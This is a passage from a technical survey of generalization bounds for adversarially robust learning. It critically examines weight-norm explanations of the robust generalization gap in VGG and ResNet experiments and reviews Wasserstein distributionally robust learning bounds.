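| $L$ layers | Spectral norms $s_j$; entrywise $\ell_1$ norms $b_j$ | $B\prod_js_j$ | $B_\varepsilon\prod_js_j\,\big(\sum_j(b_j/s_j)^{2/3}\big)^{3/2}$ |

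The upper bound for one hidden layer is from Awasthi and colleagues, and the one with $a_j$ is from Mustafa and colleagues. The last row is the uniform-cover bound of Xiao and colleagues, and the three rows with $h\sqrt L$ come from covering the weights.

For classes that cap one norm per layer, the upper and lower bounds both contain the product of the norms, the rate $1/\sqrt n$ and the size of the largest attacked input. The dependence on these factors is settled up to constants for worst-case margins, but not for the ramp loss. The ramp loss never exceeds 1, so its complexity cannot keep growing with the product of the norms.

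The factor $h\sqrt L$ appears only in the upper bounds, a gap that Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. For the earlier example of a ten-layer network of width 512 with Frobenius caps, their upper bound is about 85,000 times the lower bound from two networks. Without an attacker, the width factor is not needed under Frobenius caps. It is still an open question whether the attack makes it necessary or the proof is loose.

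Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir prove in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* that, under spectral caps, a factor of $\sqrt h$ is unavoidable even without an attacker. An $\ell_\infty$ attack changes any output, and therefore the complexity, by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt d\prod_js_j$. So the $\sqrt h$ factor remains whenever $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is small compared with $B\sqrt{h/n}$, and the true exponent of $h$ is then between $1/2$ and 1. This argument may not cover realistic attacks, because for $h=512$ and $n=50{,}000$, $\sqrt{h/n}$ is about 0.10, while $\varepsilon\sqrt d/B$ is about 0.06 at the usual CIFAR-10 radius, which is not much smaller.

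Two upper bounds can match even when the quantities they bound differ. The match between the bound in *Bridging the Gap* and the standard one therefore doesn't establish Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that standard and robust generalization have nearly identical complexity. Their bound also contains a factor of $L^{3/2}$, about 32 for ten layers, even if every weight matrix has a single nonzero entry, and no lower bound shows that this factor is necessary.

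### Why the √d can disappear under ℓ1 caps

The $\sqrt d$ in Yin and colleagues' lower bound comes from first-layer neurons that spread their weight evenly over all $d$ pixels, which a cap on the spectral norm allows.

If each row of the first matrix has $\ell_1$ norm at most $m$, the same limit applies to the linear functions inside the class, so the embedding argument gives an attack term proportional to $\varepsilon m$, with no $\sqrt d$ factor. The upper bound for row norms in the table also has no $\sqrt d$ factor.

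The bound in the last row of the table assumes a bounded $\ell_1$ norm but still contains $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. No lower bound shows that the $\sqrt d$ factor is necessary there, and it is loose for a single linear layer.

### Lipschitz functions

For one very large class, the attack can at most double the complexity. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, consider all functions with values in $[-1,1]$ and Lipschitz constant at most $G$, using the squared loss $(f(x)-y)^2$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. Let $f^+(x)$ and $f^-(x)$ be the largest and smallest values of $f$ on the perturbation set of $x$. Moving $x$ by a distance $t$ moves the whole perturbation set by $t$, so $f^+$ and $f^-$ change by at most $Gt$ and therefore belong to the original class.

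The squared loss is largest at one of these two extremes, so

$$\max_{x'}(f(x')-y)^2=\max\left\{(f^+(x)-y)^2,\,(f^-(x)-y)^2\right\}.$$

Each robust loss is thus the larger of two ordinary losses from the class. Since $\max(u,v)=\frac12(u+v+|u-v|)$, applying contraction to the absolute value shows that the complexity of the maximum is at most the sum of the two complexities. The complexity of the robust losses is therefore at most twice that of the ordinary losses, whatever the attack radius. The same inequality holds for two-class margins, because the label determines whether $f^+$ or $f^-$ matters and we can treat the two groups of examples separately.

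The robust gap is therefore at most four times the ordinary complexity plus the confidence term, but this does not imply that a trained model's robust gap is at most twice its ordinary gap. The bound is also weak in high dimensions, because the complexity of this class shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$ for $d\ge3$.

The argument does not extend to networks with fixed architecture and norm caps, because $f^+$ is generally not another network of the same kind. Without that property, the ratio has no upper bound. Suppose that the training inputs are far apart and all have label $+1$. Take the Lipschitz functions that equal 0 at every training input but can drop to $-\varepsilon G$ at a distance $\varepsilon$ from any chosen subset of those inputs. Their ordinary outputs on the sample are all 0 and so have zero complexity, but their worst-case margins have complexity $\varepsilon G/2$.

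An attack can also lower the complexity. Suppose the inputs are $-0.1$, $0$ and $0.1$, all with label $+1$, and $\varepsilon=1$. Every point the attacker can reach from the middle input is also reachable from one of the other two. So no function can have a low worst-case margin at the middle input and high ones at both others, although without an attacker an unrestricted class could produce any pattern of margins. The finding that the ARC is never below the standard complexity holds for linear classes but not for classes in general.

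### The gap of a particular model

More and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gap of an individual predictor. Suppose the labels contain noise of variance $\nu^2$, so no predictor can have a population loss below $\nu^2$. If $R_n(f)$ is the ordinary training loss, the robust training loss is at most $(\sqrt{R_n(f)}+G\varepsilon)^2$. Hence

$$\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\ge\nu^2-\left(\sqrt{R_n(f)}+G\varepsilon\right)^2.$$

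With $\nu^2=0.25$, a training loss of 0.01 and $G\varepsilon=0.1$, the robust gap is at least 0.21. The bound applies directly to a trained model that has fitted noisy labels. But it becomes vacuous once $G\varepsilon$ reaches $\nu$, and it is largest when $\varepsilon=0$, so it doesn't explain why attacks widen the gap.

No comparable result relates the ARC of a network class to the network that training produces. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work by Nagarajan and Kolter on why bounds for whole classes fail here. Gradient descent can find a function that behaves well overall but fluctuates on a fine scale, and those fluctuations make a uniform bound larger.

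In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found norm-based measures largely uninformative about ordinary test performance. Wider networks had higher test accuracy and a larger average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They prove a complexity bound that shrinks as this distance grows, but leave open whether the objection to uniform bounds applies to it.

### Data that any learner needs

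*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves a lower bound that does not depend on a class of classifiers. In the paper's model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is $y\theta$ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ in each coordinate. The unknown vector $\theta$ has length about $\sqrt d$, and $s$ is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$.

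One training example $(x,y)$ is enough for ordinary classification, since the linear classifier with weights $yx$ has an error of at most 1% with high probability. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack with $\varepsilon$ between $\frac14d^{-1/4}$ and $\frac14$, averaging $yx$ over a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples achieves the same error. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to 50%.

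In the proof of the lower bound, $\theta$ has a standard Gaussian distribution. After $n$ examples, the learner's best estimate of $\theta$ is its posterior mean $\mu$, whose coordinates have typical size about $\sqrt n/s$ when $n$ is much smaller than $s^2$. The attacker subtracts $y\mu$ from each test input. The result is Gaussian noise with mean zero for both labels, so no classifier can do better than guessing. This attack is allowed if no coordinate of $\mu$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. The largest of the $d$ coordinates is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times the typical size, so the attack works for $n$ up to about $\varepsilon^2s^2/(2\log d)$, which is of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$.

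The dimension factor in the ARC does not explain this result. A unit weight vector along $\theta$ gives typical margins of about $\sqrt d$, and the attack removes at most a quarter of that. The inputs have length about $s\sqrt d$, which is of order $d^{3/4}$, so the term $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ hardly changes the complexity. The margin bound therefore requires about $\sqrt d$ examples with or without an attack. This is roughly right for a constant attack radius, but without an attack one example is enough. Robust learning needs more data in this model because the ordinary problem is so easy, which a bound that holds for every classifier in the class does not capture.

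The number of examples needed for robust accuracy also depends on the distribution. In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate of the input is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the true pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. One example again suffices for ordinary accuracy, but robust linear classifiers need a number of examples that grows roughly like $\sqrt d$ when $\varepsilon$ is of order $d^{-1/4}$. Rounding each coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$, whichever is nearer, undoes any attack with $\varepsilon<1$, so a learner that rounds first needs no extra data. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a thresholding step to networks trained on them sharply reduced the number of examples needed for robust accuracy.

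## Weight norms of adversarially trained networks and the robust generalization gap

Theoretical bounds on the ARC do not show which of their factors matter in trained networks. Xiao and colleagues investigated this by measuring the weight norms of 88 networks. Adversarial training consistently produced larger norms than standard training, and also larger generalization gaps. They conclude that the weight norm is a crucial factor in the robust gap. Their data show a correlation, but the evidence that norms cause the gap is weak. The other factor in their explanation, which comes from the attack itself, cannot account for the size of the robust gap.

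### The VGG experiments

Xiao and colleagues trained VGG-11, VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19, convolutional networks named after their number of layers, for 200 epochs on 10,000 to 50,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They usually set the weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, to $5\times10^{-4}$. The attack was PGD with $\varepsilon=8/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, using 20 steps in training and 40 in testing. The table below gives the errors of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10.

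| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45% |
| Standard | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial | Original | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34% |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90% |

For each network, they also divided the product of all the layers' Frobenius norms by the margin $\gamma$, defined as the 5th percentile of the margins on the training images. For adversarially trained networks, they measured the margins on attacked images.

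On CIFAR-10, the norm products run from roughly $10^9$ for the smallest networks to $10^{15}$ for the largest. For each architecture, adversarial training gave a larger product than standard training. It also gave smaller margins, whether $\gamma$ was set to the 1st, 3rd or 5th percentile. But the margins all lie between about 2 and 9, so they affect the ratio much less than the norms do.

The result also holds for the largest $\ell_1$ norm of any row, which the second version of their theorem uses. That version avoids a factor of $\sqrt d$, which is 55 for CIFAR images, but the products for VGG-16 rise to around $10^{21}$ or more, so the bound is much worse.

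On CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained networks again had larger norms, but they performed poorly. With 50,000 images, VGG-16 reached 63% accuracy after standard training and only 19% robust accuracy after adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues consider this training set too small for studying trends in the norms.

### A factor from the problem and a factor from training

Their explanation of the gaps splits each bound into two factors. The first depends on the data, the architecture and the attack:

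$$C_{\mathrm{std}}=\frac{B\sqrt L}{\sqrt n},\qquad C_{\mathrm{adv}}=\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{L\log L}}{\sqrt n}.$$

The standard version is from the bound of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, and the adversarial one is from the weight-cover bound. The second factor depends on what training produces:

$$W=\frac1\gamma\prod_{j=1}^L\|W_j\|_F.$$

Xiao and colleagues then treat each gap as proportional to its bound. They attribute the rise from 26.34% to 58.90% to $C_{\mathrm{adv}}$ being larger than $C_{\mathrm{std}}$, since the two gaps of the adversarially trained network share the factor $W_{\mathrm{adv}}$. They attribute the rise from 10.45% to 26.34% to larger weight norms, since the two gaps on original images share the factor $C_{\mathrm{std}}$. They regard the larger $C_{\mathrm{adv}}$ as unavoidable but think better training might reduce the weight norms.

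The fourth combination, a standard network under attack, doesn't fit this pattern. Its bound is proportional to $C_{\mathrm{adv}}W_{\mathrm{std}}$, which exceeds $C_{\mathrm{std}}W_{\mathrm{std}}$, so the gap should be larger than 10.45%. The measured gap is zero because the attack succeeds on every training and test image.

Xiao and colleagues reasonably exclude this case as degenerate. When the training error is already 100%, the test error cannot be higher, so the gap does not measure generalization. The margins on attacked images are also negative, so no positive $\gamma$ gives a useful margin bound. But excluding it leaves only two comparisons to support the explanation.

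### Why the robust gap is larger than the standard gap

The first of those comparisons can be explained without a theory of complexity. The adversarially trained network has almost no training error with or without an attack, so its two gaps are essentially its two test errors. The robust test error can't be smaller than the ordinary one, because an attacker may leave the image unchanged. The robust gap must therefore be at least as large as the standard gap, up to the 0.02% robust training error. The difference of 32.56 percentage points comes from test images that the network classifies correctly without an attack but misclassifies under one, and its size still needs explaining.

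The two bounds do not predict this size. Leaving out constants, as Xiao and colleagues do, the ratio of the two problem factors is

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{adv}}}{C_{\mathrm{std}}}=\left(1+\frac\varepsilon B\right)h\sqrt{\log L}.$$

With $L=19$ and $h=512$, the largest number of channels in VGG-19, this is about 900. The robust gap is 2.2 times the standard gap.

Almost all of the 900 comes from the width $h$. *Bridging the Gap*, by the same lead author, has a uniform-cover bound with no explicit width factor, so it calls the two complexities nearly identical. The final version of the VGG paper appeared two years later but still uses the width factor to explain the larger robust gap. It is still unknown whether the attack makes that factor necessary when Frobenius norms are capped.

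Without the width factor, the attack only increases the input's effective length, by about 6% for CIFAR-10 images. If gaps were proportional to bounds, a standard gap of 26.34% would then correspond to a robust gap of about 28%, less than half the measured 58.90%.

The effect of the attack radius supports the same conclusion. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 networks trained at radii of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. Robust overfitting is fairly mild at 2/255 and more severe at the larger radii. Yet going from 2/255 to 8/255 increases the norm of the attacked input by less than 5%. The radius must therefore act mainly through what the network learns, which the problem factor does not include.

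Part of the difference may come from the margins. A bound on the standard gap should use margins on original images, which are at least as large as those on attacked images. Xiao and colleagues use the attacked margin for both gaps of the adversarially trained network, so their standard bound is larger than it needs to be. If the original margins are twice as large, the correct bounds would differ by a factor of two for this reason alone, but the paper doesn't report the original margins.

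### Bounds in the billions

Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the size of the bounds. For the VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the bounds exceed $10^9$, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Since the bounds shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, reducing them from $10^9$ to 1 would take $10^{18}$ times as many images.

The measured errors give a rough idea of the true complexity. More and colleagues reverse the generalization theorem: if any function in a class has a large gap, the complexity of the class must be at least half that gap, minus a confidence term. The same step works for the margin bound. The robust test error of VGG-19 is 58.92%. By the choice of $\gamma$, about 5% of the attacked training images have a smaller margin, and the confidence term is about 2.2 percentage points. Treating PGD as the exact attack, any class that contains this network has an ARC of at least

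$$\frac{0.589-0.05-0.022}2\approx0.26.$$

The ARC of losses between 0 and 1 is also at most $1/2$. Raising the weight caps can't double the complexity of a class containing this network, but it can increase the norm product without limit. A bound of $10^9$ is therefore too large by a factor of at least two billion.

Valid bounds also differ in how they depend on the norms. If Dudley's integral is stopped at 1 in the weight-cover bound, the norm product appears only inside a logarithm. At the sizes measured here, tripling the product raises this logarithmic bound by less than 2%, while the bound that Xiao and colleagues use triples. Both are uninformative for these networks, since VGG-16 has at least 14 million weights and there are only 50,000 images. But the logarithmic bound is far smaller, and it gives no reason to expect the gap to be proportional to the norm product.

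The measured gaps are not proportional to the norm product across architectures. From VGG-11 to VGG-19, the norm product grows by a factor of thousands, while the gaps stay in much the same range. Xiao and colleagues note that larger networks naturally have larger norm products, and they compare only networks of the same architecture. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves the bound unable to explain differences between architectures.

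Depth also magnifies small differences in the norms. If the layers of one sixteen-layer network have norms about 7% larger on average than those of another, its norm product is about three times as large.

### Changing the norms without changing the network

Two networks can compute the same function but have different norm products. For example, suppose a network has two hidden ReLU neurons, each with an incoming weight vector of length 1 and an outgoing weight of 1. Both layers have Frobenius norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2. Multiplying one neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises the product to 10.1.

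Dividing by the margin, which cancels the effect of rescaling a whole layer, does not help here because the margin hasn't changed.

Batch normalization, a common type of layer, makes the problem worse. It rescales the previous layer's outputs to a standard size, so doubling all of that layer's weights doubles the norm product but has essentially no effect on the predictions or the margin. Many versions of VGG use batch normalization, but Xiao and colleagues don't say whether theirs do.

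Limiting the norms of some layers may also increase the norms of others. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that limiting the spectral norms of the convolutional layers in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 raised those of the batch-normalization layers that followed. The networks still became slightly more robust, possibly because the combined norm of each pair of layers fell. Measuring only the convolutional layers' norms would have exaggerated the change in norm.

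These examples show that the norm product cannot cause the gap, because one can change it without changing any prediction. At most, the gap could depend on some property of the function that training usually changes along with the norms.

### Correlations across many networks

A much larger experiment found only a weak relationship between weight norms and the robust gap. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) evaluated 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks at $\varepsilon=8/255$, varying eight training choices, including architecture, training method, data augmentation and early stopping. They compared each measure with the gap using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure puts every pair of networks in the same order as the gap, $-1$ if it reverses every pair, and about 0 if it does no better than chance.

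| Networks compared | Product of Frobenius norms | Product of spectral norms |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.18 | −0.13 |
| Same architecture | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Similar loss on attacked training images | 0.11 | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.18 means that the network with the larger Frobenius product also has the larger gap in about 59% of pairs. Within one architecture, this holds for about 68% of pairs, which supports Xiao and colleagues' decision to compare networks of the same architecture. When Kim and colleagues changed only one training choice other than the architecture, the average correlation was between 0.35 and 0.62, but it varied greatly between settings.

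A network's average loss on the attacked training images predicts its gap much better than its weight norms do. The correlation is $-0.78$, so networks with a lower training loss tend to have larger gaps. Among networks with similar training losses, the correlation between the Frobenius product and the gap drops to 0.11. This suggests that large norms predict a large gap mostly because both accompany a close fit to the training data.

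The results for margins are mixed. In the bound, a larger margin makes the complexity term smaller, but networks whose predicted probabilities had a larger average margin on attacked training images tended to have larger gaps (correlation 0.79). The 10th-percentile margin is closer to the $\gamma$ in the bound, and a measure that uses its inverse agrees with the theory, with a correlation of 0.35.

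Kim and colleagues also examined more than 100 published robust networks. The correlation for the Frobenius product was 0.10 overall and 0.12 within an architecture on CIFAR-10, and 0.17 and 0.30 on CIFAR-100. The newer networks use different activation functions and training data, which may weaken any relationship with the norms.

Earlier studies of ordinary generalization reached similar conclusions. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested 40 measures and found that many norm-based ones correlated negatively with generalization. They also warned that correlation doesn't show that a measure causes generalization. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, looked for a measure that worked in every setting they tried and found none.

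### Changing the norms during training

Deliberately reducing the norms gives better evidence than a correlation. Xiao and colleagues did this with weight decay, and adversarially trained VGG-16 and VGG-19 networks had smaller norm products and smaller robust gaps with it than without it.

The effect on the gap was small compared with the effect on the norms. Across all training-set sizes in this experiment, with and without weight decay, the norm products for VGG-19 span about five orders of magnitude, while the robust gaps all lie between about 57 and 69 percentage points.

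They then trained VGG-16 with stronger weight decay, from $10^{-3}$ to $9\times10^{-3}$. The gap was smallest between about $3\times10^{-3}$ and $7\times10^{-3}$, but the training error rose across the whole range. At $6\times10^{-3}$ and above, the 5th-percentile margin was negative, so the network misclassified at least 5% of the attacked training images. At $9\times10^{-3}$, the training and test errors were both 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

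A smaller gap therefore did not mean better robustness. Xiao and colleagues chose a weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$ for their main experiments because it gave the best robust accuracy. The smallest gaps occurred with weight decay at least six times stronger, where the gap shrank because the network fitted the training images less well, not because it made fewer errors on new ones.

The smallest weight norm they report is $6.01\times10^{12}$, at a weight decay of $4\times10^{-3}$, still about three times the $1.90\times10^{12}$ from standard training. But they also say the norm kept falling as weight decay increased, so the smallest norm should have occurred at the strongest setting. The two statements agree if $6.01\times10^{12}$ is the norm product divided by the margin, the quantity in the accompanying plot.

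The persistent difference is consistent with their hypothesis that a network needs large weights to fit attacked training images. If so, no training method could reduce the norms without losing some training accuracy.

Weight decay shrinks the norms, but it can also make each update larger relative to the weights. In a network with batch normalization, halving the weights of a normalized layer doubles their gradient without changing the function the network computes. At the same learning rate, each update is then four times as large relative to the weights. Any effect of weight decay on the gap could come from these larger steps.

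Norm penalties don't reliably prevent other failures of adversarial training. An ablation in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) tests two simple ways of restraining the weights in training with a one-step attack. With an $\ell_2$ penalty, the network still lost its robustness late in training. Clipping weights that were large relative to the mean helped somewhat, but training was unstable and the failure could return at any time.

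Farnia, Zhang and Tse's gains with spectral normalization are more encouraging, and suggest that limiting how far each layer can stretch its input can help, at least for AlexNet. *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights* (2022) also reports better robustness and generalization than plain adversarial training. But its method controls the correlations between weights, so it does not test whether smaller norms would help.

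### Norms and curvature together

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, combine the norm of each layer with the curvature of the training loss. Their index comes from a PAC-Bayes argument that adds random noise of variance $\sigma_j^2$ to the weights of layer $j$. For some constant $\lambda$, the noise contributes

$$\frac{\|W_j\|_F^2}{2\lambda\sigma_j^2}+\sigma_j^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_j),$$

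where $H_j$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacked training loss with respect to $W_j$. The first term favors more noise, and the second favors less. At the best value of $\sigma_j^2$, the sum is proportional to $\|W_j\|_F\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(H_j)}$, and the index adds this quantity up over the layers.

The index avoids the problem with batch normalization. Doubling the weights of a normalized layer multiplies $\|W_j\|_F^2$ by four and divides $\mathrm{Tr}(H_j)$ by four, so their product stays the same. But the index is not a bound on the gap, because Xu and Zhang drop a term that compares the network with its noisy versions on new data.

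For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the index followed the robust gap over 200 epochs of adversarial training. The weight norms mattered most early on, but the curvature mattered more after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, which is when robust overfitting usually sets in. The norms alone would therefore miss much of the growth in the gap.

Xu and Zhang also adjusted the learning rate whenever the index exceeded a threshold. With the usual schedule, robust test accuracy peaked at 53.04% and ended at 46.35%. With their method, it peaked at 53.80% and ended at 52.98%. The peak rose by less than one point, so the method's main effect is to prevent the late decline. A cyclic learning-rate schedule that ignores the index also prevents most of the decline, ending at 50.85% after a peak of 52.02%. The experiment shows that the learning rate strongly affects robust overfitting, but not that the weight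 norms do.

Lee and Chung offer an explanation in which the norms play no direct role. They followed individual test images from the epoch with the best robust accuracy to the end of training. The network still correctly classified the clean versions of many images that had lost their robustness. They argue that the network keeps the useful features but also memorizes noise in the training images. The noise distorts the decision boundary, bringing it closer to these test images, so a small perturbation can push them across it. Memorizing the noise could well require larger weights, in which case the norms and the robust gap would grow together even though neither causes the other.

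## Wasserstein distributionally robust learning

The attacker considered so far can move each input by at most $\varepsilon$. Distributionally robust learning is a parallel theory in which the adversary can change the whole data distribution, subject to a limit on the total movement. Researchers have proved generalization bounds for this problem since 2017, and several of these results also bound the robust test error. But they usually bound it by something other than the robust training loss, so they are less informative about the robust generalization gap.

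### Moving probability instead of points

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into another. A transport plan pairs each example $(x,y)$ from a distribution $P$ with an example $(x',y)$, so that the paired examples follow a distribution $Q$. For an order $m\ge1$, the distance is

$$W_m(P,Q)=\left(\inf\,\mathbb E\,\|x-x'\|^m\right)^{1/m},$$

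where the infimum is over all transport plans. Labels stay fixed in this version. In the limit $m=\infty$, the distance is the smallest $t$ for which some plan moves almost no mass farther than $t$.

The Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $P$ contains every $Q$ with $W_m(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$. For a loss $g(x,y)$, the worst-case risk over this ball is

$$\mathcal R_{\varepsilon,m}(P,g)=\sup_{W_m(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q\,g(x,y).$$

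Wang and colleagues note that order $m=\infty$ gives ordinary adversarial training. Each example can then move up to $\varepsilon$ regardless of how far the others move, so the adversary moves each one to its own worst-case input, and the worst-case risk is the average robust loss. A finite order limits only an average over the distances moved, so the adversary can move some examples far and leave others unchanged.

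Suppose there are two training inputs on a line, at 0 and 0.8, and the loss is 0 at points below 1 and 1 at all other points. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a pointwise attacker cannot move either input as far as 1. An adversary of finite order can use the whole budget on the input at 0.8, which is 0.2 from an error.

| Order $m$ | Mass moved from 0.8 to 1 | Transport used, $\mathbb E\,\lvert x-x'\rvert^m$ | Worst-case risk |
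|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 (the whole example) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.001 | 0.125 |
| ∞ | none | none | 0 |

Because $W_m$ never decreases as $m$ grows, a ball of finite order contains the $\infty$-ball of the same radius. The worst-case risk is therefore at least the robust risk, so any upper bound on the worst-case risk also bounds the robust test error. Like the semidefinite relaxation and the tree transform, the worst-case risk is an upper bound that can be much larger than the robust risk.

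Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, give an example in which the adversary's extra freedom helps the learner. Training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, but shifted inputs can go up to 2. A safe rule has a loss of 1 on every input. A fragile rule has zero loss on inputs below 1 and a large loss, say 100, on inputs of 1 or more. Ordinary training always picks the fragile rule. Against a pointwise attacker with $\varepsilon=0.001$, the fragile rule's robust risk is only 0.1, still lower than the safe rule's. A Wasserstein adversary of order 1 with the same radius can move every input that lies within 0.045 of the boundary across it, which raises the fragile rule's risk to about 4.5.

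Training against this adversary on a sample picks the safe rule if some example lies within 0.1 of the boundary. It therefore fails with probability $0.9^n$, or 12% for 20 examples and 0.5% for 50. The loss of 100 never appears on the training inputs, so the ordinary Rademacher complexity of the two rules doesn't depend on it. For this reason, Lee and Raginsky measure complexity with covers that are accurate at every possible input.

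### A price on transport

The supremum over distributions looks harder than the pointwise maximum, but it has a simple dual form. Replace the limit on transport with a price $\lambda$ per unit, and let

$$g_\lambda(x,y)=\sup_{x'}\big\{g(x',y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|^m\big\}$$

be the most an adversary can gain from one example after paying for the move. Then

$$\mathcal R_{\varepsilon,m}(P,g)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{\lambda\varepsilon^m+\mathbb E_P\,g_\lambda(x,y)\big\}.$$

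One direction takes a single line. For any plan within the budget,

$$\mathbb E\,g(x',y)=\mathbb E\big[g(x',y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|^m\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\|x'-x\|^m\le\mathbb E_P\,g_\lambda(x,y)+\lambda\varepsilon^m.$$

Rui Gao and Anton Kleywegt proved that the best price gives equality for upper semicontinuous losses.

In the two-point example with $m=2$, the optimal $\lambda$ is 25. The penalty for moving mass from 0.8 to 1 is then $25\times0.04=1$, which equals the loss the move adds, so $g_\lambda$ is zero at both inputs. The worst-case risk is $\lambda\varepsilon^2=0.25$, as in the table.

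For a fixed $\lambda$, the search over distributions becomes an average of $g_\lambda$ over examples, so the standard generalization theorem applies to the class of transformed losses $g_\lambda$. If two losses differ by at most $\zeta$ at every input, their transforms also differ by at most $\zeta$, because both subtract the same transport cost. If the input space has diameter $\Delta$, changing $\lambda$ by $t$ changes $g_\lambda$ by at most $t\Delta^m$. A cover of the original losses, combined with a one-dimensional grid of $\lambda$ values, therefore covers all the transformed losses. The same reasoning gave the covers over perturbation sets, but here the cover must be accurate over the whole input space.

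### How the bound depends on the radius

Lee and Raginsky assume that losses take values in $[0,C]$ and are $G$-Lipschitz, and that the input space is bounded. Let $N_\infty(\zeta)$ be the covering number when distance means the largest difference at any input, and let $\hat g$ minimize the worst-case risk on the training sample $P_n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal R_{\varepsilon,m}(P,\hat g)-\inf_g\mathcal R_{\varepsilon,m}(P,g)\le\frac{48}{\sqrt n}\int_0^\infty\!\sqrt{\log N_\infty(\zeta)}\,d\zeta+\frac{48\,G\Delta^m}{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon^{m-1}}+3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

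This compares the trained model with the best one in the class. The proof also bounds the gap between the worst-case risks on the population and on the training sample.

The middle term comes from the range of the dual variable $\lambda$. Since the loss is $G$-Lipschitz, an adversary with average budget $\varepsilon$ can raise the risk by at most $G\varepsilon$. In the dual form, the increase at the optimal $\lambda$ is at least $\lambda\varepsilon^m$, because $g_\lambda\ge g$. Hence $\lambda\le G/\varepsilon^{m-1}$. For $m=1$ neither this limit nor the bound depends on the radius $\varepsilon$. For $m=2$ the middle term doubles whenever the radius halves, and it does not shrink as $n$ grows if the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

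This blow-up is an artifact of the proof. The transformed losses also lie in $[0,C]$, so Dudley's integral can stop at $C$. A calculation not in the paper then replaces the middle term with

$$\frac{24C}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{1+\log\left(1+\frac{G\Delta^m}{C\varepsilon^{m-1}}\right)}.$$

For $m=2$, $C=G=\Delta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the published term is $4{,}800/\sqrt n$ and this one is about $57/\sqrt n$. The radius matters only logarithmically.

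Lee and Raginsky also prove a version that doesn't require every loss to be Lipschitz, only that one loss in the class grow no faster than $\|x-x_0\|^m$ away from some point $x_0$. Comparing the minimizer with that loss shows that the minimizer's dual variable is at most of order $1+(\Delta/\varepsilon)^m$, so the published bound for this version depends on the radius even for $m=1$.

### Training at a fixed price

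Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, choose the price in advance and minimize the average of $g_\lambda$ on the training set, usually with squared Euclidean distance as the cost. A higher price means a weaker adversary. For losses in $[0,C]$ and a fixed $\lambda$, the covering argument gives their certificate in the following form. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, for every loss in the class and every radius,

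$$\mathcal R_{\varepsilon,2}(P,g)\le\lambda\varepsilon^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^ng_\lambda(x_i,y_i)+\frac{24}{\sqrt n}\int_0^C\!\sqrt{\log N_\infty(\zeta)}\,d\zeta+C\sqrt{\frac t{2n}}.$$

The paper's error term multiplies the integral by $\lambda$. That factor cannot belong there, because changing the unit of distance would change $\lambda$ but not the risks or the product $\lambda\varepsilon^2$.

The certificate requires only bounded losses, but computing $g_\lambda$ also requires the loss to be smooth in the input. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is $\beta$-Lipschitz. Subtracting $\lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2$ lowers the curvature by $2\lambda$ in every direction, so the adversary's problem is strongly concave when $2\lambda>\beta$, and gradient ascent finds its maximum. ReLU networks don't have Lipschitz gradients, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding worst-case perturbations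 for these networks is NP-hard. They recommend smoother activations, such as the exponential linear unit (ELU).

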